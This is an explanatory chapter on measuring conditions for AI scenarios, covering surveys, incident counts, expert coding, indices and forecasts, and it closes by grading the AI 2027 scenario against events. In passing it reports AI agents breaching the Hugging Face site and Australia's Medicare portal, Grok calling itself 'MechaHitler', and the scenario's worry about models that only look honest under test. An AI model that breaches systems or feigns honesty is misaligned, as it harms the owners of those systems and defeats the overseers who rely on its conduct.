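The same reading can also mean opposite things. If the United States and China set up a hotline for AI incidents and nobody uses it for a year, there may have been no incidents, or the two governments may have stopped talking. Analysts mostly measure social and political conditions with opinion surveys, counts of events, expert coding and composite indices.

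### Opinion surveys

A survey suits conditions about what people believe or feel, such as the considerable public opposition to AI in Slow Burn. Researchers draw a random sample, ask everyone the same question, and weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education and other respects. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

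Here p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked.

*Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (Tyson and Kikuchi, 2023) reported a Pew Research Center survey of 11,201 American adults. In the summer of 2023, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 38 percent in December 2022. The sampling-error formula gives a margin of about 0.9 percentage points. Weighting makes the true margin somewhat wider, but chance could not plausibly explain a 14-point rise.

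The main error in interpreting surveys is usually to treat an answer as evidence for a condition that the question did not cover. Sampling is rarely the main problem. For example, a respondent who is concerned about AI because of fake videos, a child's homework or human extinction may still use a chatbot every day. To test whether opposition deters organisations from adopting AI, as it does in Slow Burn, a survey would have to ask managers whether they had dropped or delayed an AI project because customers or voters objected.

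Changing the wording of questions can distort an opinion survey, as it did with the Census Bureau's figures on AI use. The Trump administration now calls AI "superintelligence", or "SI". Pollsters who adopted the term would probably get more worried answers even if nobody's opinion had changed, because the word suggests machines far smarter than people.

### Counting events and incidents

People who count AI incidents have to decide what qualifies, find reports, remove duplicates and date each incident. Their totals can differ widely depending on what they decide qualifies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would probably notify each other if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the two countries to focus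 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The Hugging Face break-in fits Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's. It could also count as one incident or as nearly 700. If it counts as one, it has the same weight as an agent deleting someone's emails, so a useful count needs severity levels as well as a total.

A count also depends on whether people notice incidents and report them:

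recorded incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose 100 serious incidents happen in a year, and developers detect half of them and disclose 40 percent of those. The record contains 20. If a new law raises disclosure to 80 percent, the next year's record contains 40, even though AI has become no more dangerous. This may soon matter, because Triolo thinks both governments would need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home before a US–China channel could work. Anyone tracking a security condition would then see recorded incidents rise just as the two countries were beginning to cooperate.

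Disclosure can also take months. According to VOA, Australia said that an OpenAI agent breached the government's Medicare health data portal in June 2026, but the public did not learn of it until September. A count of second-quarter incidents made at the end of July would have omitted it. If neither the company nor the government had disclosed the breach, outside databases would still not contain it.

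The Hugging Face attack became public much sooner because the victim noticed it and disclosed it three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. A count may therefore include an incident promptly but list the wrong cause or none.

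Late reports can change published totals. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* gave 123 incidents for 2023, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. The next year's edition reported 233 incidents for 2024 and an increase of 56.4 percent. That implies a 2023 total of about 149, so about 26 incidents for 2023 had been added to the database since the first count. Comparing the first published figure for each year gives an increase of 89 percent.

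The 56.4 percent compares a total that had an extra year to grow with one that did not, though neither percentage is simply wrong. The safest practice is to record both when an incident happened and when it became public, and to compare years only after the same waiting time. A resolution rule for 2030 might count incidents that happened in 2030 and became public by the end of 2031.

### Expert coding

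When a condition has no obvious event to count, it can be measured by expert coding, in which specialists read the evidence and place each case on a scale whose levels have written descriptions. The best-known example in political science is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. At the lowest level of its media censorship scale, the government's attempts to censor are direct and routine. At the highest level, such attempts are rare, and the responsible officials are usually punished.

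V-Dem usually has five or more experts code each question for a country. It does not simply average their answers, because two people may see the same situation but draw the line between levels in different places. Its statistical model treats the true state of the country as a hidden value, z. A coder perceives z with some error, e, and chooses a level by comparing the result with personal boundaries:

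choose level k if (boundary below k) < z + e ≤ (boundary above k)

Suppose two coders both perceive a value of 2.5. The lenient coder's boundary between levels 2 and 3 is 2.3, and the strict coder's is 2.7. The lenient coder will record a 3 and the strict coder a 2, although they agree about the facts.

The model can estimate the boundaries because coders also rate some of the same cases, including short descriptions of invented countries. If one coder repeatedly gives lower scores than the others to identical descriptions, the model estimates stricter boundaries for that coder and adjusts for them. It gives less weight to coders whose answers are erratic. V-Dem publishes a range of uncertainty with each estimate, and the range widens when coders disagree in ways the model does not account for.

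The model cannot correct an error that all the coders share. If they read the same alarming news and all become more pessimistic, the estimate falls and its uncertainty range may stay narrow. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argued that this might have happened with expert ratings of democracy. They found little sign of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, even though expert-coded scores had fallen. V-Dem researchers replied that many modern attacks on democracy leave those objective measures unchanged. The dispute is hard to settle because experts are most useful for judging what those measures miss.

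### Scoring global cooperation in September 2026

The UK government's axis for global cooperation is a form of expert coding, and the events of September 2026 are a good test of it. The Government Office for Science defines 1 as military rivalry, fragmentation, conflict and disrupted supply chains. At 5, countries share standards and supply chains are fairly stable, though strategic competition and military use of AI persist. The axis describes 2030, so a score for 2026 is only a starting point.

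Late that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue would meet by November, according to a White House statement cited in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

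Trump's other actions that week were mixed. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

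In the example below, two careful coders who know all this divide the axis into four parts. Their scores are invented, but each follows from a defensible reading of the evidence.

| Part of the axis | Evidence | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry and military use | Trump gives priority to beating China and refuses "brakes" | 2 | 2 |
| Conflict and fragmentation | a longer trade truce, and plans for an incident channel | 4 | 3 |
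| Shared standards | a dialogue and a voluntary accord among US companies | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chains | plans for lower tariffs, but continuing chip controls and mineral shortages | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | 3 | 2 |

Coder A treats an agreement between presidents as real progress, since the governments could have refused to discuss AI. Coder B gives credit only for rules and institutions that already operate. They disagree more about the accord. Coder A sees it as a possible model for international standards, while Coder B points out that it involves no cooperation between countries, since American companies signed it with their own president.

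The two coders also read the trade news differently. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the two countries had extended their trade truce by two months and agreed on a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction. Coder A takes this as a sign of more stable supply chains. Coder B notes that the tariff plan covers "non-sensitive" goods, which presumably exclude the most advanced AI chips, and that American concerns about rare earth shortages remained unresolved.

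The one-point difference between the coders matters because Slow Burn scores 3 for cooperation and Open Frontier scores 2, while their AI capabilities are almost the same. Coder A would therefore see the world moving towards Slow Burn on this axis, and Coder B would see it moving towards Open Frontier. V-Dem's model could not correct for the disagreement, because two coders and one case are not enough to estimate where either coder draws the boundaries between scores.

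Later observations could settle much of the disagreement, provided that the coders agree on them in advance:

- **Meetings:** officials from both countries hold the promised dialogue, and both governments confirm it.
- **An operating channel:** both governments name the staff responsible, agree on a threshold for notification, and exchange at least one test message or real report.
- **A shared standard:** both publish the same requirement for advanced models, such as a test that developers must run before release.
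- **Verified compliance:** inspectors or auditors whom both sides accept confirm that developers follow the standard.

The first two would persuade Coder B that the September agreement was more than an announcement. If neither has happened by mid-2027, Coder A should lower the score. The last two are necessary for a score near 5. They may come late, if at all, because even the optimistic Augmented Growth scenario describes countries' compliance as hard to confirm.

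US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out some of the aims in November, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command of the technology. Exchanging practices falls short of adopting a shared standard, so a coder would need to decide beforehand how much credit to give it.

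Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, which gave the coders new evidence, but the American and Chinese accounts differed. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described an agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) included both his account and one from China's state news agency, Xinhua, which said Xi had told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese account describes a proposal about AI in general, while the American one describes an agreement about military decisions.

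VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Coder A might raise the score because the two leaders had at least discussed the subject. Coder B would leave it unchanged until both governments published the same commitment. The coders would also need a rule on whether a meeting between presidents counts as the dialogue promised for November or officials must hold a separate session.

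A count of the dialogue's meetings could go wrong because the two governments use different names for it. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while a Chinese spokesman called it the artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A search of official documents for one name would miss meetings recorded under the other. The governments' different aims matter more. China wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, while Trump told the Shenzhen summit that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". So the two governments could meet regularly for years without approaching the shared standards at the top of the axis.

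### Composite indices and their weights

A composite index combines many measures into one score, which usually serves to rank countries. Its producers choose the indicators, convert them to a common scale such as 0 to 100, assign weights that add up to 1, and calculate:

score = (weight₁ × indicator₁) + (weight₂ × indicator₂) + …

The consultancy Oxford Insights has published the Government AI Readiness Index since 2017. Its 2021 edition had 42 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. In 2020 the firm also tried out a separate index of responsible AI use in 34 countries, based on inclusiveness, accountability, transparency and privacy. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, notes that the United States and Britain were among the leaders in readiness but ranked poorly for responsible use. Oxford Insights left responsible use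 out of the main index in 2021, and Erkkilä argues that including it could have changed the ranking significantly.

The weights given to readiness and responsible use can change which of two countries ranks higher. For example, a hypothetical Country A might score 88 for readiness and 45 for responsible use, while Country B scores 76 and 75.

| Weight on responsible use | Country A | Country B | Leader |
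|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.0 | 76.0 | A |
| 25% | 77.3 | 75.8 | A |
| 33% | 73.7 | 75.7 | B |
| 50% | 66.5 | 75.5 | B |

The countries' ranking changes when responsible use has a weight of about 29 percent. If responsible use joined the three existing groups as an equal fourth, it would receive 25 percent and Country A would stay ahead. If the producers thought it slightly more important, Country B would lead. No measurement can determine the right weight, because it depends on how much one cares about responsible use.

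A country's rank in a composite index depends partly on how the index weights its indicators, which people often overlook. A careful user would recalculate the ranking with several reasonable sets of weights and report how often the order changes. For tracking scenarios, it is usually better to use the one relevant indicator on its own, because an improvement in broadband can hide a decline in accountability in the combined score.

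Erkkilä's larger objection is that these indices contain policy assumptions. He traced the data behind seven of them, from the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index to newer rankings of AI readiness, and compared what they measured. Only three of the 42 indicators in the Government AI Readiness Index concerned AI specifically: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI start-ups worth over $1 billion it had, and how many AI research papers it had produced. Much of the rest came from older measures of innovation, digital government and competitiveness.

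A ranking of cities' AI readiness contained no indicator specific to AI, and most of its data described whole countries. It measured diversity by how open immigration policy was to highly skilled people. The same ten organisations supplied 87 percent of the data for the older indices of competitiveness, innovation and talent.

Erkkilä argues that this borrowing turns AI policy into a contest for talent, data and investment. A government that wants to climb the ranking has a reason to attract engineers but little reason to protect people from biased decisions. Ranking producers measure readiness for AI with habits from earlier economic policy, even if they present AI as a revolution. He thinks this makes governments less likely to consider alternatives such as global regulation of AI.

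The producers have a reasonable defence. Oxford Insights explained that many values behind responsible use were hard to quantify and that worldwide data were scarce. An index limited to new, AI-specific data would cover fewer countries and might have its own errors. For example, the Global AI Index, from the media company Tortoise, has far more AI-specific content, but 72 percent of its data comes from companies. It counts AI engineers with LinkedIn profiles, for instance, which would understate their number wherever engineers seldom use the site.

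Erkkilä gives strong evidence about how the indices are built, but he does not test whether governments changed their policies because of a ranking. The claim that the indices steer policy therefore rests mainly on earlier research into rankings in other fields. The more immediate problem for a scenario tracker is that a rise in "AI readiness" may have nothing to do with AI. A country that trains more engineers and installs faster internet connections can raise its score as easily in Slow Burn as in Augmented Growth.

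### Pairing AI scenarios with scenarios of society

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, argue that understanding a technology's effects requires considering the world in which it arrives. They use the atomic bomb as an example. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, and researchers discovered fission in December 1938. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, near the end of a world war, and the Cold War arms race followed.

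Virmajoki and Laakkonen then imagine the same discoveries a decade or so earlier. Several governments might have had the atomic bomb in the early 1930s, during the Depression and the rise of Hitler. They might have used it in regional wars, or fear of it might have prevented a larger war. The physics would have been identical, so an observer who tracked only the technology could not have told these histories apart.

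One proposal is to write two sets of scenarios, one for AI and one for its surroundings, and then "inject" each AI scenario into several of the surroundings scenarios. The surroundings can be as large as world politics or as small as a single organisation. In the proposal's example, universities use an AI method that groups related research papers. If the universities are trying to break down barriers between disciplines, the method could suggest collaborations between researchers who use different words for similar subjects.

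The approach is also useful for choosing indicators, although Virmajoki and Laakkonen do not develop it for that purpose. For example, if the US–China trade truce holds, regular use of the two countries' incident channel is only weak evidence of cooperation on AI, because the governments are getting along on many subjects. If the truce collapses and they keep using the channel, that is much stronger evidence. An analyst could write down both interpretations in advance and track general relations between the countries as a separate condition.

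Pairing AI scenarios with scenarios of society can also produce too many combinations. Five AI scenarios and four scenarios of society give 20 combinations, and ten indicators would then need 200 separate interpretations. Virmajoki and Laakkonen offer a conceptual framework but no method for deciding which combinations deserve attention. They also accept that historical thought experiments lack direct evidence, since nobody can observe a 1930s with atomic weapons. A tracker might keep only two or three social settings that would change how people interpret an indicator.

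The UK scenarios combine AI capability with social conditions, because adoption and cooperation are among their axes. This makes the stories coherent, but it ties each level of capability to a few social outcomes. The Government Office for Science mentions one future that its scenarios mostly leave out, in which AI becomes very capable but legal, cultural or organisational barriers keep adoption low. Separate sets of scenarios for capability and social conditions would have made that combination harder to overlook.

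### Forecasts of political risks

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members also forecast a vote on three AI scenarios, estimated the probabilities of some of these conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. For several questions, respondents gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

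One question was whether the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50 percent by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, and to powers under the EU's AI Act that would take effect in August. Others thought voluntary restraint like Anthropic's would make government action less necessary, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

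The US directive against Anthropic's models came two days after the survey closed. Under the question's rule, it did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Someone who followed only this question would therefore have recorded no change on the day the US government cut off foreign users.

Another question used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw about a 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian, bringing the total to at least four, and a 5 percent chance of five or more. Experts with higher estimates argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

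The index runs from 0 to 10 and classes a country as authoritarian at 4 or below. All eight democracies scored above 7 in the edition for 2024, so a government could weaken its courts, press and elections considerably and still score well above that threshold. A fall of, say, one point would be a better early sign of concentrated power.

The panel also considered a major harm event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median probability of such an event by 2050 was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. If one occurs, experts gave a 50 percent chance of it happening by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough 31 percent chance of an event by that date. The most common expectation was a failure in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack. In either case, investigators may take a long time to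 establish what AI contributed.

The pace of AI progress strongly affected estimates of the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such catastrophes this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. Some thought AI would become involved in nearly every path to disaster, while others thought the dangers that do not involve AI were also large.

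For nearer dates, the panel forecast cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. A loss of $70 billion may be only weak evidence of rapid progress, because the forecasts for that scenario are widely spread, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. If the forecasts for slow progress have the same proportional spread, and both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a loss of exactly $70 billion would be only about 1.6 times as probable under rapid progress as under slow. Reported losses also depend on how many victims report them to the FBI.

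### A poor number or a structured judgement

A number can be useful even when it is a poor proxy, because other people can check it, compare it across years and use it to score a forecast. The panel could ask about authoritarianism in 2040 only because the answer could be read from an existing index. Numbers also reveal disagreement. If the two coders had only called cooperation "fragile but promising", they might never have noticed that one gave credit for announcements and the other didn't.

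But people tend to remember the number and forget its definition. Readers can't tell from an average cooperation score of 2 or 3 whether the difficulty lies in chip supplies or in military rivalry, and these call for different responses. Governments may also start trying to raise the score without cooperating more, an example of Goodhart's law. If each meeting raised a country's score, for instance, diplomats could hold more meetings without reaching any agreements.

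Words can preserve what the number discards, such as the difference between a directive that blocks a release and one that withdraws access afterwards. Their weakness is that a writer can adjust them after the fact. A *structured judgement* limits this by answering the same questions on every occasion: what has happened, how good the evidence is, and what would change the assessment. For cooperation at the end of September 2026, it might read:

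The United States and China have agreed to hold an AI dialogue and open an incident channel, but they have announced no opening date for the channel and no shared safety standard. The accord among US companies is voluntary and does not involve China. Confidence is moderate, because most of the evidence comes from official statements. An agreed threshold for reporting incidents would improve this assessment. A missed November meeting or new limits on chip or mineral supplies would worsen it.

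Both coders could probably agree with this description, although they gave different scores. It also records facts that a third person can verify, such as whether the channel has an opening date. But nobody can average fifty such paragraphs or calculate a likelihood ratio from them.

For cooperation and human control, the structured judgement is therefore the better main record, with a few yes-or-no observations attached that can later resolve a forecast. Numbers should be the main record where an institution already measures the condition consistently, as with a survey that keeps its wording. If users insist on a score for cooperation as well, the coders should publish both scores, 3 and 2. An average of 2.5 would suggest that they had found the world halfway between two levels, when they had disagreed about whether a promise counts.

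## Grading a published scenario against events

Many scenarios describe a single future state, so nobody can grade them until its date arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. It describes a series of dated events, so readers could start checking it within months. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its research. During 2027, AI goes from fully automating the company's programming to superintelligence, and the story then splits into two endings.

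In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo compare the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. They graded 15 numerical predictions separately from the prose. Seven were about computing power, and the others included a coding benchmark, time horizons, the leading company's revenue and valuation, and *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it.

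### From a metric to a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo wanted to know how fast events were moving relative to the story, so they expressed each result as a pace. A pace of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast. In its simplest form the calculation is:

pace = months the story takes to reach a value ÷ months it really took

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario was published. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI reached it after six months, in October, so its pace was 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, of the scenario's. Private companies' valuations move in steps, when investors buy shares, so a reading taken a month earlier could have shown no progress.

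The pace measured on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, depends heavily on the date of the reading. The team predicted a rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5. That is 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace if scores rise in a straight line. By the end of the year the best score was 81 percent, a gain of nine points. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the predicted time for that gain was about three and a half months, but it took nine months. The pace is then 0.38, twice the earlier figure.

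Revenue ran slightly ahead. OpenAI's reached about $20 billion a year, against a predicted $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results by summarising each category and then averaging across categories. Different versions of this method gave 58 to 66 percent, which they reported as roughly 65 percent. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They trusted those figures less because computing power would make up nearly half of the total, and most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. Their reason is sensible, but they gave it alongside the results, and the choice of method changes the result by up to 26 percentage points.

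In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70 to 90 percent in August, and Kokotajlo used about 75 percent for his own forecast. Progress may have sped up, but the group had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation. Dropping a slow measure raises the average even if progress has not changed. For example, if five measures run at 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0, their mean is 0.66, but without the slowest it is 0.78.

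### From a pace to a date

The group then used the pace to forecast. Its milestone in August was the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75 percent of the story's pace, the group expected this in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. The conversion stretches the calendar:

real date = 3 April 2025 + (months to the milestone in the story ÷ pace)

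Both of the group's dates fit a milestone about 20 months into the story, around December 2026. The table shows when that milestone would arrive at other paces, along with the end of the story's takeoff, which comes 33 months in.

| Pace | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | January 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | October 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | June 2027 | December 2028 |
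| 90% | February 2027 | April 2028 |

The same change in pace shifts later milestones by more. Raising the pace from 60 to 90 percent brings the automated coder forward by 11 months and superintelligence by 19 months.

Stretching the scenario's calendar works only if one multiplier holds for the whole scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted in February that it would. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, simple stretching put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, and adjusting for that moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

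The August update also included a method for estimating when the automated coder would arrive without using the scenario's story. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as the group calculated from staff surveys at Anthropic, the date is November 2027.

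Two other methods, based on revenue and time horizons, gave similar dates when the AI Futures Project ran them in its full model, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. The group conceded that its existing views might have subconsciously biased those choices, and that Lifland had seen the simple model's result before settling on his own estimates of uplift.

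### Measures that ran at different speeds

If a single multiplier applied to the whole path, every measure should give roughly the same date. The next table applies the same 20 months to each measure's pace. The valuation and benchmark figures come from the simple calculations above, and the others from the group.

| Measure | Pace | Automated coder at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at 80% success, against a path from the group's 2025 model | 1.04 | November 2026 |
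| The same horizon, against the path on the group's original graph | 0.66 | October 2027 |
| OpenAI's valuation in October 2025 | 0.33 | April 2030 |
| SWE-bench Verified in August 2025 | 0.19 | end of 2033 |
| Uplift in AI software research | 0.17 | January 2035 |

The dates are more than eight years apart, which shows how much the result depends on averaging the measures, although nobody would seriously forecast the automated coder from OpenAI's share price alone. The two time-horizon rows use identical measurements but differ because the graph the group originally published contained an error. As a result, even a measure that was on schedule could look a third too slow.

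Uplift is the measure most closely tied to the scenario, because the takeoff happens when AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent was based on benchmarks and data centres, while uplift stood at 17 percent. One of the graders replied that the low number mostly reflected a revised estimate of the level of uplift, and that uplift's rate of growth was less of a problem.

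The AI Futures Project had estimated uplift for early 2025 before METR published an experiment in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools. The group then lowered that estimate. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario, so uplift had barely changed in a year when measured from the original starting point, though it had grown from the corrected one. A slow pace on this measure could therefore reflect either slow growth or a wrong starting estimate. The group acknowledged that a pace figure was less natural for uplift than for its other measures.

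By November the same part of the scenario seemed to be ahead of schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimates for Anthropic to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. It came 19 months after the scenario's publication instead of 24, so the pace was about 1.26 times the scenario's. Three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4 percent chance under even the group's most aggressive model.

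The comparison isn't exact, because the 1.7 describes one company's overall progress and the earlier figures described software research. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Mother Jones that the debate most urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. Still, all of the update's forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace a company's best human researchers sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

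Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the same months, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew slowly and fell further behind both *AI 2027* and METR's trend. Both readings can be right if AI saves a lot of time on short, well-defined research tasks while long projects still depend on people. In that case the scenario is early on one condition and late on another, and averaging the two would not describe what happened.

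### Grading the sentences

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's prose by quoting it passage by passage and writing a short verdict under each. They found most of it on pace. In the story, companies advertise agents as personal assistants in mid-2025, but few people use them. The graders called this correct and cited OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which was released in July with an animation of it booking a trip and then had trouble attracting users. The story also describes coding agents that work like employees and take instructions through Slack or Teams. The graders accepted the comparison to employees but noted that people did not give the agents many instructions through those apps.

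The group gave some passages lower marks. In the scenario, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, whereas the group thought the real leader was at most two months ahead. In August it called the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, since China did not appear to have merged its AI projects or given them overwhelming priority. It thought the section's smaller claim that Chinese models are about six months behind was basically right, because Epoch AI's capability index shows a gap of about seven months.

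Outside graders have been more favorable on some points. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and put progress one month behind the story. That is hard to reconcile with the coding benchmark, on which the best model was still four points short in December. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argued that the story had held up well on the uneven success of agents, citing the underwhelming results of OpenAI's checkout feature in a trial with Walmart and the enormous gains in coding.

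Many of these sentences are weak tests because they would fit several futures. "Many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows" was probable in 2025 whether progress was slow or fast, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. In the story, companies also update their models frequently instead of finishing them once. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted this as a success, but a reader who had taken "frequently" to mean every day or week gave it a B or B-minus. The same reader asked how anyone could grade the size of the leader's advantage when the graders had not named the leader.

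In another passage, OpenBrain trains its model to follow a written specification of how it should behave. The graders admitted that companies were already doing this when the story appeared, so it was an easy prediction. The next passage, in which OpenBrain's researchers cannot tell whether the model is honest or has only learned to look honest when tested, is much harder to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong objected that claims about alignment remain close to unfalsifiable until something goes badly wrong. Graders may therefore be unable to assess the most important condition in the story before that happens.

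In *AI 2027*, there are no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or abused users. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This would have clearly contradicted the scenario, but a footnote limits the claim to behaviour that users did not encourage, and users had only partly prompted Grok's. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who graded the scenario, called the incident a potential counterexample and left the question open.

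### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

*AI 2027* attracted attention partly because of Kokotajlo's record. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the next five years of AI year by year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he got nearly all of it right, with three exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would first beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

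Two of the three events came early and the third didn't happen, so no single pace would fit this scenario either. Kokotajlo had expected the Diplomacy result after about four years, but it came after little more than one. In the propaganda case, the technical condition held, since language models did become able to write persuasive text, but the social condition failed.

The verdict needs some discounting, partly because it comes from a post that one of the co-authors wrote to introduce *AI 2027*. A fair grade would also compare the predictions with what other well-informed people expected in 2021, since some of the hits may have been common opinion among researchers. Kokotajlo has said that he meant to continue the story all the way to artificial general intelligence but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. His score therefore excludes the part that would have been hardest to get right.

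A pace of 65 or 75 percent also looks different when compared with other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic. A scenario that ran somewhat too fast may therefore have been closer than most other forecasts.

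A missed prediction is not always a reason to change one's timeline. Forecasters in a survey about 2025 overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88 percent, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group should not update much on having overestimated benchmark scores. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow benchmark progress, and others because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real ability. Slow benchmark progress supports the first view but has little bearing on the second.

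### Detail and probability

Even a scenario whose individual claims mostly prove correct is unlikely to come true as a whole. If a scenario makes 20 independent claims and each has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The claims in *AI 2027* depend on one another, because fast research makes several of them more likely at once. The chance that they are all true would therefore be higher than the product of their separate probabilities, but still far below the 90 percent that a reader might infer from high grades on individual claims.

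In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones are valuable as specific hypotheses even when a particular one is improbable. The AI 2027 team aimed for the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail, and hoped that it would "rhyme with reality".

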